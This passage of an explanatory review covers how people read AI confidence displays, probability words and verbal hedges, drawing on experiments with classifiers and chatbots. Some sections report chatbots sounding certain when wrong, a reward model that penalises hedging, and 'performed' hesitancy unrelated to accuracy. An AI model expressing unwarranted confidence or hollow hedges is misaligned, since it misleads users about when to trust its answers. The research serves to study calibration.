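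An alarm usually has one narrow purpose. In the simulated plant, every alert meant that a container might be faulty, and the reliability of each kind of alert stayed the same. A chatbot may answer questions about tax, cooking and medicine within an hour, and the same confidence label could mean something different in each subject.

The fault rate was fixed too, and an alarm's reliability depends on it. In the simulated plant, where 30% of containers were faulty, 88% of the red alerts from the three- and four-level alarms were real. If only 5% had been faulty, 46% of the red alerts would have been real with the same detector and thresholds. A chatbot's error rate changes with the topic, the user and the model version, so a warning that worked well in testing could be wrong more often after an update that made the model more accurate. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under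 Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) points out that users also have to adjust their trust when a system's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other sources.

People also use the two kinds of system differently. An alarm interrupts someone who is doing something else, while a chatbot user has usually asked a question and is waiting for the answer. Graded signals help people divide their attention, but this benefit may matter less in a conversation. It could matter more with an agent that works in the background and occasionally asks for help, since its user has to decide which requests are worth an interruption.

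Graded alarms have been most useful when people had to respond without any other information, as the students in the simulated plant did. Chatbot users can often check an answer, and when checking is quick, a simple warning may work nearly as well as a graded one because users can find out whether the warning was right.

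## How people interpret probabilities, advice and confident speech

Most chatbot users will not have the training that participants in the alarm experiments had, so they will probably read a confidence display much as they read other people's statements about what is likely. Psychologists have studied for decades how people interpret probability words, judge confident speakers and use advice, and their results suggest where people will misread a display.

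### What "likely" means to different people

People choose very different words for the same probability. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) reviews an experiment in which 20 people used 111 different phrases to describe 11 probabilities, each shown as a spinner with part of its disc coloured.

Even for one person, a word covers a range of probabilities. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (1986), Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues described this range with a membership function, which scores each probability from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the word. For one reader of "likely", 40% might score 0, 60% might score 0.5 and 75% might score 1. They also asked people for the lowest and highest probability that each word could mean. The typical range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". People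 agree most about words for probabilities near 0%, 50% and 100%, and least about the words in between.

The meaning of a probability word also depends on the event. US weather forecasters could use "chance" in official rain forecasts only for probabilities of 30% to 50%. But when forecasters read medical statements, they took "chance" to mean 39% on average when the event was a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and 18% when it was a flu shot having life-threatening effects. They seem to have combined the word with their own beliefs about how common each event was. Chatbot users may likewise take "likely" to mean a lower probability for a rare diagnosis than for a common one, even if the model's confidence is the same. Numbers are less vague than words, but context also affects how people interpret them.

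In another experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, one person saw a spinner and described the chances to a second person, who used the description to bid for a gamble. The second person generally took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the first had intended. This may be one reason why, in a survey of 442 students, 65% preferred to express probabilities in words but 70% preferred to receive them as numbers. Users may therefore prefer a number even where a designer finds it natural to write "fairly likely".

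### Adding numbers to the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) asked 223 people what the IPCC meant in 13 sentences that used these terms. Some participants saw only the words, some could also open the table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each word.

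A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Adding ranges to the sentences raised the median estimate for "very likely" from 86% to 90% and lowered the estimate for "very unlikely" from 33% to 17%. Later experiments repeated the comparison with climate reports in many countries and with US intelligence reports. The table shows how many of people's best estimates fell within the intended range.

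| Experiment | People | No range in the sentence | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate report, 2009 | 223 | 47% | 59% |
| Climate reports in 17 languages, 2014 | almost 11,000 | 27% | 40% |
| Intelligence reports, 2019 | 924 | 59–65% | 82% |

The benefit is consistent, but many readers still misunderstood the words even when they could see the numbers. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the 2014 gain was largest for the most extreme words, with about twice as many correct readings. Part of the problem may be that the IPCC's definitions overlap, so an event with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". The intelligence reports used ranges that did not overlap, which may help explain the higher figures in the last row.

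The position of the numbers also matters. In the intelligence-report experiment, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, also tested two other formats. One group had a link to a table of definitions, and another had a tooltip that showed the range when the reader moved the mouse over the word. Fewer than half of the people in each group ever used the feature. The researchers compared the range each person thought a word covered with the official range. If the official range is 5–20% and someone answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the tooltip and 66% with the range printed in brackets.

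Another remedy is to change the definitions to suit the readers. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes new definitions based on what Americans said the words meant to them. About 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations agreed with these definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

These differences can change what a user does. Suppose a designer puts "very likely" beside answers that are 95% likely to be right, and a user who needs 90% confidence reads the label as 86%. That user will check all of those answers. At the costs used in the earlier examples, each check costs twice the average cost of accepting the answer.

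### Why people believe a confident speaker

People tend to assume that a more confident speaker is more likely to be right. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, and it is a reasonable starting point because confidence and accuracy often go together.

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people judge two witnesses to a car accident, one more confident than the other. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, people at first found the more confident witness more credible, but favored the less confident one after learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about something else they had done that day.

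This reversal can be sensible. Suppose a speaker claims to be 95% sure, and a listener thinks it equally likely that such claims are right 95% of the time or only 60% of the time. An error is eight times as likely if the true rate is 60% (40% against 5%). After seeing one error, the listener should lower their estimate of the chance that the speaker's next 95% claim is right from 77.5% to about 64%. If the speaker had claimed to be only 60% sure, an error would have been equally likely either way, and the listener would have no reason to change their mind.

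MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) concluded that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they have evidence about the speaker's calibration. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) examined what happens when that evidence is hard to get. In its first experiment, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, then received an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The fictional adviser's stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and the adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them. Participants learned the true weight after each of these five. Confidence made the accurate adviser more credible, but the confident adviser who was wrong received low ratings.

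In the second experiment, people either couldn't get information about the adviser's accuracy or had to pay for it. Confident advisers now had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in paying to see an adviser's past results when the adviser was more confident. Overconfident advisers can therefore escape detection, because their confidence discourages people from checking their accuracy.

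Chatbot users are usually closer to the second situation than the first, because they seldom see five errors in a row, each corrected at once. Likewise, in the experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier, people relied more on accurate assistants only when they learned the right answers. We should therefore expect users to trust an overconfident chatbot less on tasks where they find out about its mistakes, such as writing code that has to run, and to miss the overconfidence on tasks where they don't.

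### How far people move towards advice

When an answer is a number, researchers can measure how much a piece of advice changed it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses that a stranger weighs 150 pounds, hears an adviser say 180 and changes the guess to 160. The guess moved 10 of the 30 pounds toward the advice, so the weight on advice is 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.33. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it.

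People typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, even when averaging the two estimates would be more accurate. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. It does little harm when the adviser is no better than the person, and most harm when the adviser is much better. If their errors are independent and equally large on average, moving halfway halves the person's mean squared error, and moving a third of the way still reduces it by 44%. But if the adviser's mean squared error is only a quarter of the person's, it is best to move four-fifths of the way. That reduces the person's error by 80%, compared with 53% for moving a third of the way.

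The best weight can even exceed 1 when the estimates are probabilities. Suppose a user is 60% sure of an answer, and a model independently gives the same answer with 90% confidence. Multiplying the odds, as in the earlier examples, gives 93%, so the user should end up more confident than the model. A user who moves a third of the way toward the model's estimate will stop at 70% and may check the answer unnecessarily.

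Many chatbot answers don't allow such compromises. A user who thinks the capital of Estonia is Tartu can keep that answer or switch to Tallinn, but can't average the two. For these answers, researchers have to count how often people switch, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews.

### Why people neglect a good decision aid

People who overestimate their own judgment may not even look at the advice. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, cite a formula that helped emergency doctors identify patients with acute heart disease. The doctors used it accurately while it was compulsory, but once it became optional, they used it for only 2.8% of patients.

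In their own first experiment, 114 students predicted whether potential jurors would support legal suicide for terminally ill people. The jurors were real survey respondents, and the students saw five facts about each, such as age and religious attendance. About half the students could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction and the probability that it was right. They knew the equation had been right 77% of the time on the data used to build it.

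Those students opened the prediction in 30% to 43% of cases, depending on whether they had received feedback earlier. They got 65% of their answers right, but their average confidence was about 76%. Students without the equation got about 61% right, and the equation itself got 74% right on new cases. Afterwards, the students who had the equation estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with it. The group without feedback estimated 61% and the group with feedback estimated 49%, but both groups had been right about a quarter of the time.

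This does not prove that overconfidence caused the neglect, because students who disliked statistics also opened the equation less often. The third experiment provides better evidence. Enhanced feedback about calibration reduced students' overconfidence, and they then relied more on the equation and made better judgments.

In an earlier experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people chose which of three baseball players had won an award, with the help of a simple rule that was right about 75% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball used the rule less, felt more confident and did worse. Moderately knowledgeable users may therefore gain less from an accurate confidence display than beginners, because they are less likely to consult it.

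### When the adviser is a chatbot

In experiments with chatbots, people have relied on advice far more than egocentric discounting would suggest. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked each person six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. Some people could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that the model almost always got wrong.

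In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without AI, and 6% and 3% when AI was available. The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| How people got the advice | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
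|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically, with payment reminders | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically, with payment reminders | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only people with money at stake saw the reminders. When advice was available on request, people asked for it less often if they had money at stake. In all three experiments, having money at stake made people with AI more accurate. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. With reminders and advice on request, people with AI lost an average of about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent.

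AI also made people more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence ratings without money at stake rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, although the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

The contrast with egocentric discounting may arise because these participants did not have to answer before seeing the advice, and many had no answer of their own to favour. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* cites earlier work in which people relied on AI most when it expressed high confidence and they had little confidence themselves. But people with AI attempted more questions and got fewer right, so the AI must have replaced some answers that would have been correct, as well as supplying missing ones.

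All five experiments used only wrong advice, so they don't show that people decline too rarely when a chatbot is usually right. If the advice had been right 80% of the time, someone who always followed it would have earned 6 cents per question on average, and declining would usually have been a mistake. The experiments also had no group that got advice from a person or a reference book, so part of the effect may come from having an answer at hand, whatever its source. They did not test whether a low confidence score would have made people decline more often.

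People also rated false health information from a chatbot as more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, in an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). The 477 participants asked the chatbot a health question, and it replied with false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One reply said that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

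Liao and Sundar also compared a small warning icon, an optional button for checking the evidence, a compulsory button and no verification feature. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with the option chose to check. People who click an optional button may be more sceptical to begin with, so checking may not explain all of the difference in trust. Like the film questions, this experiment used only wrong answers, so it can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or simply more trusting of both.

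### Predictions for a confidence display

Most of this research did not involve confidence displays, but it leads to predictions that experiments with such displays could test. The predictions about words have the most support, because the results hold across many languages and several kinds of text. The predictions about chatbots have much less evidence behind them.

| Prediction | Result that would contradict it |
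|---|---|
| Users shown "very likely" will give estimates closer to 50%, and differ more, than users shown "very likely (over 90%)" | The two groups' estimates are equally high and equally varied |
| A range printed beside a label will improve understanding more than the same range behind a link | Users understand the label equally well either way |
| Users will read the same label as a lower probability when the answer describes a rarer event | Their estimates don't change with how rare the event is |
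| If users never learn the right answers, raising the scores on wrong answers will make users accept more of them | Acceptance of wrong answers stays the same |
| If users do learn the right answers, an error marked 95% will reduce their later reliance more than an error marked 60% | Both errors reduce reliance equally |
| Users who overestimate their own accuracy will open an optional display less often than equally accurate users who don't | Both groups open it equally often |
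| At the same displayed confidence, users will accept more wrong answers written in a conversational style | Style makes no difference once a score is visible |
| A low score on a wrong answer will make users decline more often, but less often than users without AI | Users with a low score decline no more often than users with no score, or as often as users without AI |

Two of these effects could mask each other when results are averaged across participants. People who are sure of themselves may ignore the display and keep their own answer, while people with no answer may follow the model whatever its score. Asking participants how sure they are before they see the model's answer would separate the two groups, though it may also make some participants stick to their first answers.

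## Showing confidence as a number or label beside the answer

The simplest confidence display puts a number or label, such as "85%" or "high confidence", next to the answer. Researchers first tested these displays with classifiers and later with language models. People usually followed the model more often when the score was high, but their decisions did not always improve.

### Why following the score did not improve decisions

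In an influential early test, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year (*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*). Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age and occupation. They made a prediction, received information about a classifier's prediction, and then chose which of the two to use as their final answer. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

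Half of the participants saw a confidence score, which told them the model was "correct N times out of 10" on similar individuals. Separately, the researchers hid the model's prediction from half of the participants, who had to decide whether to use it without seeing it.

Without confidence scores, people used the model's predictions about equally often at every confidence level. With scores, they used them significantly more when confidence was above 80%, even if they couldn't see the prediction. Below 80%, the scores made little difference.

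Final accuracy did not change significantly. On these cases, participants working alone were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. When the model was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so they had few answers to switch. People could not improve on the model when it was unsure, because they were less accurate than it was at every confidence level.

The researchers had tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding one fact, marital status, from the model. But the model was almost as accurate without it (83% against 84% on a random test set), so the extra fact gave those participants little advantage. Unlike many chatbot users, the participants also could not look up the answer.

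### Scores compared with explanations

If a score isn't enough, a designer might add the model's reasons. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried this with a chart showing how much each fact contributed to a prediction. The chart did not help people tell good predictions from bad ones, but only nine people saw it.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger comparison in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, with about 100 people in each condition. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

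On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that most influenced the AI reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. In the beer and law tasks, an explanation of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

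Every group that saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence score, so the experiment does not show that the score caused the improvement over working alone. The answer by itself might have helped just as much. The experiment shows that explanations added little benefit beyond the confidence score, at least for the tasks and explanations tested.

Bansal and colleagues also tested a display that varied with the AI's confidence. It always showed reasons for the AI's answer, and when confidence was low it added reasons for the second most likely answer. People then agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers, but again their accuracy did not significantly improve.

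*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with probabilities in two tasks. In one, people chose the missing panel of a visual pattern from eight options. In the other, they answered law-school admission questions. Each participant saw ten AI answers, six of them correct. In the table, "corrected" means that the person rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

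| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
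| Law questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In the puzzles, people corrected errors in 30 out of 80 chances with probabilities and 13 out of 80 with explanations. However, each display had only 20 participants, and the differences in correction across the task's four displays narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .055). Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while a specialised image model called DCNet supplied the probabilities, and the researchers picked a separate set of puzzles for each condition. The gap could therefore come from the puzzles or from the kinds of mistake each model made.

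On the law questions, people who saw explanations were more accurate than any other group and than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. People who saw probabilities would have done better by accepting every answer. ChatGPT-5 had written those probabilities itself and often gave very high ones to wrong answers, so they did little to warn people of its errors. The tasks also differed in their models and in how well words suited the problem, so we can't tell from the study which difference reversed the result.

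The puzzle probabilities contained more information than people used. The researchers calculated the effect of a simple rule that took the AI's answer if its top option led the next by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule would have accepted 95% of the AI's right answers, while people accepted 76%. The calculation used answers from only 20 people, and no one has tested the rule on a new group, but the result suggests that people were rejecting answers that the display gave them good reason to accept.

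### Overall accuracy or accuracy on similar cases

A designer can show how reliable the model is in general, how confident it is in this case, or how often it has been right in similar cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested all three with 272 people, who predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right on 80% of the cases participants saw.

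To find similar cases, the researchers trained a second program, a decision tree, to predict where the AI would go wrong. The tree sorted people into groups by characteristics such as age. The display showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, such as 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy. Participants did 10 practice cases and then 40 scored ones, and learned the right answer after each.

| What people saw | Average score |
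|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI, by about two more correct answers in 40. They were also the only groups to beat the AI's own accuracy of 80%. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so it may have differed in other ways.

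The next table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that people would follow the AI, compared with seeing only its prediction. A value of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Extra information | AI right | AI wrong and unsure | AI wrong but confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence in this case | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

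An overall figure of 80% made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. The two figures that varied from case to case helped people accept right answers and reject wrong answers with low figures, but they also made people more likely to accept wrong answers with high figures. The net effect depends on how common those high-figure errors are. The researchers had arranged for half of the AI's errors to have high figures, so people would probably have gained more from a score that gave fewer errors high figures.

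*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article for physicians that uses the same study, overstates this result. Its abstract describes information about similar cases as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". In the study, people who had that information were significantly more likely to follow the AI's confident errors than people who saw only the prediction. They followed these errors slightly less often than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not significant.

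The study also can't show that similar cases give better warnings than the model's confidence. The researchers chose cases in which both figures were above 80% or both were below it, so the two displays never gave conflicting signals.

A chatbot's confidence score can be right on average but too high for one topic, like the score for tax questions in the earlier example. The chatbot's accuracy on similar questions could correct this. But if the display showed the same figure for every tax question, an accountant couldn't use it to tell which answers were more doubtful.

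Such figures are unreliable when they are based on few cases. For example, 82.5% could mean the model got 33 of 40 similar questions right, which leaves a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. "Right on 33 of 40 similar questions" is less misleading than "82.5%" because it shows how little evidence there is.

Designers can also describe in words where an AI tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that people who knew which kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong overrode more of those errors. They also relied on the AI more when no warning applied. This extra reliance helped because the AI was more accurate in those cases, but it would do harm if the designer had missed an important weakness.

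### What people think "85% confident" means

A reader has to know what a score measures before using it. In the interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, eight Americans aged 16 to 29 looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. Some versions showed 85% or 30% confidence, and others a "high" or "low" label. Everyone agreed that it would help to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the confidence meant. Several switched between meanings during an interview.

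| What the reader takes "85% confident" to mean | What the reader might do |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Check it if a mistake would be costly |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Look for the part that is wrong |
| 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites | Judge whether the source is good |
| The system has already checked the answer | Skip the check |

The first two meanings can give very different numbers. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 85% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 20%. A reader who takes 85% as the chance that the whole answer is right will trust the answer far too much.

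Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact, but some thought a percentage was vague unless the chatbot explained how it had calculated the number. One said that "high confidence" was enough for a simple question but wanted a percentage for a question about a drug, ideally 100%, though no system can truthfully guarantee that.

The interviews with eight young people can reveal possible misunderstandings, but not how common each one is. The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking a chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. A display that appears automatically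 would reach people who wouldn't think to ask for one, though we can't tell from the survey whether they would use it.

### How much a score changes people's judgments

The same project included an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, calculating acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug. The answer appeared alone or with one of five additions: a confidence label, a confidence percentage, a more prominent label in a speech bubble, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The displays that included confidence showed it as either high or low.

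People rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 for accuracy on a five-point scale, and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference was statistically significant but small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about as much, which suggests that most people couldn't tell from the text whether the chatbot was right.

The average rating was well above the middle of the scale even when the confidence shown was low. This is surprising for the people who saw "30%", since anyone who read that as the chance of being right should have thought the answer was probably wrong. But the gap in ratings between high and low confidence did not vary significantly with the type of display. People who saw a number, either 85% or 30%, gave an average rating of 3.66 overall. Many of them may have ignored the number or taken it to mean something else.

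Labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between displays were no longer significant. Trust then depended mostly on whether the chatbot had been right, rising by about 0.5 points after a right answer and falling by about 1.4 after a wrong one.

Trust also fell more, on average, among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence. This may be partly because high confidence had raised their expectations. The researchers suggest that chatbots should err towards low confidence, since confident mistakes damage trust the most. But scores that are too low can lead people to check more than they need to. In the earlier example, a user who took understated scores at face value checked every answer, including those that were 95% likely to be right.

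The experiment measured first impressions, not reliance. People saw only one answer, so they couldn't compare a high score with a low one or learn whether the scores were accurate. They also had nothing to decide, so they had little reason to study the display. A small change in ratings could accompany a larger change in behaviour among people who were already close to checking the answer.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which is also a chapter of Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports a fact-checking experiment that did measure a decision. In it, 208 people each judged eight claims with help from a small language model. For each claim, they saw the model's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two documents the model had used. They then chose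 either to use the verdict or to do more research.

Participants used the verdict 63% of the time when the model's certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was below. Higher scores could not have helped them find the right verdicts, because the researchers had made the model right equally often at both levels. Participants still told right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, using 73% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones. They probably did so by relying on the documents, which they said they had used in 68% of their decisions, compared with 31% for the certainty score.

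Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Neither explanation significantly changed how often people used the verdict. People who saw no explanation opened the documents more often, which may have made up for the missing information. Everyone saw the certainty score, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it.

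The score also had a confusing scale. One display said that a claim was false "with 31% certainty". If that were the chance that the verdict was right, the opposite verdict would have been 69% likely, and the model should have given that one. The researchers had derived certainty from entropy, which can produce low numbers even when the model gives a verdict a high probability. For example, if certainty is one minus the entropy in bits, a verdict with a probability of just over 81% has a certainty of about 31%. A reader who took the 31% for a probability would have misjudged how likely the verdict was to be right, even if the model's probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

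### Choosing the number, the levels and the wording

A number is most useful when users have different stakes. Suppose 50 answers are 95% likely to be right and another 50 are 85% likely, and the display marks all 100 "high confidence". With the costs used earlier, 100 for an accepted error and 10 for a check, a user who sees the numbers should accept the first 50 answers and check the rest, for a total expected cost of 750. A user who sees only the label can't tell the two groups apart, and the expected cost is 1,000 whether they accept all the answers or check them all. But if an error costs only 50, both users should accept everything, so the label is as good as the number.

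Trust ratings are a poor reason to prefer labels. Labels received slightly higher ratings than percentages in the screenshot experiment, but half of the answers were wrong, so more trust was not necessarily better. A designer can also combine a label with a percentage range, as in "high confidence (90–95%)". The experiments with climate and intelligence reports suggest that the range would help people interpret the label, although none of the studies in this section tested it.

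The program should derive the label and the number from the same estimate. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) asked language models how confident they were that code they had just written dealt with a particular problem. The models could assess the same code differently depending on whether they had to answer with a percentage or a category. The two questions were also worded differently, so the scale may not be the only cause. Still, a designer who asks the model separately for a label and a percentage may display two that disagree.

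The alarm experiments suggest that people with one clear decision to make may need only a few confidence levels. The amount of calibration data also limits how many levels are useful, because a few hundred graded answers can't show whether a score should be 83% or 84%. Rounding to the nearest 10%, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy did, avoids this false precision but can put an answer on the wrong side of a user's threshold. For example, an answer with an 86% chance of being right would appear as "9 times out of 10", and someone with a threshold of 90% might accept it when they should check it. Rounding down would be safer for that user but would also cause some unnecessary checks.

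The wording should state what the percentage measures. Users could read "85% confident" in any of the four ways the interviewees did. A designer who has run the necessary tests could instead write "In tests, 85 out of 100 answers with this score were completely correct", which rules out most of those readings and makes clear that the system hasn't checked this particular answer. No experiment described here has compared the two wordings, but a designer could easily do so by asking a few dozen users what each one means and whether they would still check the answer.

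## Having the model state its uncertainty in words

A chatbot can express doubt in the answer itself, for example by writing "I'm not sure, but I think it's Tartu". This needs no special interface, so it also works in a voice assistant. But people disagree about how likely "likely" is, so a phrase is a less precise guide than a number to how far they should trust an answer. The wording also has to match the chance that the answer is right, and by default it often doesn't.

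### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers can infer a model's confidence from its ordinary prose. In the two main experiments, 301 people read questions with a model's answers and explanations, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models, all since replaced by newer ones, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-4o mini for trivia questions.

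The participants never saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The calibration gap is the difference between the calibration error of the participants' estimates and that of the model's confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and the participants' estimates separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the results for the models' default explanations.

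| Model | Model's ECE | Readers' ECE | Model's AUC | Readers' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing, and much less well than the models' confidence scores did. The calibration gap was large for the exam questions but only about 0.02 for the trivia questions, where the model's confidence tended to be too low.

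The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from, so readers who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. This selection may explain part of the calibration gap, but it doesn't explain why readers were so much worse than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones.

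### Longer explanations are more convincing

In the second experiment, the models wrote nine versions of each explanation. Each version expressed low, medium or high confidence and gave reasons at length, briefly or not at all. Long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, and versions with no reasons had about nine.

Readers gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are low partly because the confidence wording in this experiment did not depend on how confident the model was. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A chatbot that hedges and then argues at length for its answer may therefore undo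 some of the hedge's effect.

### Why chatbots rarely hedge

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers included a phrase expressing confidence or doubt. When the prompt asked for such phrases, 65% included one, but most of the models expressed certainty more often than doubt. Only 53% of the answers that sounded certain were right, compared with 32% of those that sounded doubtful.

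If a chatbot says nothing about its confidence, users may assume that it is sure. In the kind of trivia game described earlier, 25 people relied on answers with confident openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on answers with hedged openings about 10% of the time. They also relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues trace the shortage of hedges to the way developers train chatbots on human preferences. People choose between pairs of responses, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. One public reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The human preferences in its training data were much less lopsided, with hedges appearing in 5.0% of the responses people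 rejected and 4.5% of those they chose.

Simply making models hedge more would not solve the problem. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found that "performed" hesitancy was about twice as dense in texts by language models as in texts by people, whether experts or not. A phrase that appears regardless of how likely an answer is to be right can't help readers decide which answers to check.

### Choosing a phrase to match the model's confidence

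Steyvers and colleagues propose a simple rule with two thresholds. For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 65% and 75%, and the rule works as follows:

1. A program calculates the model's confidence in its answer.
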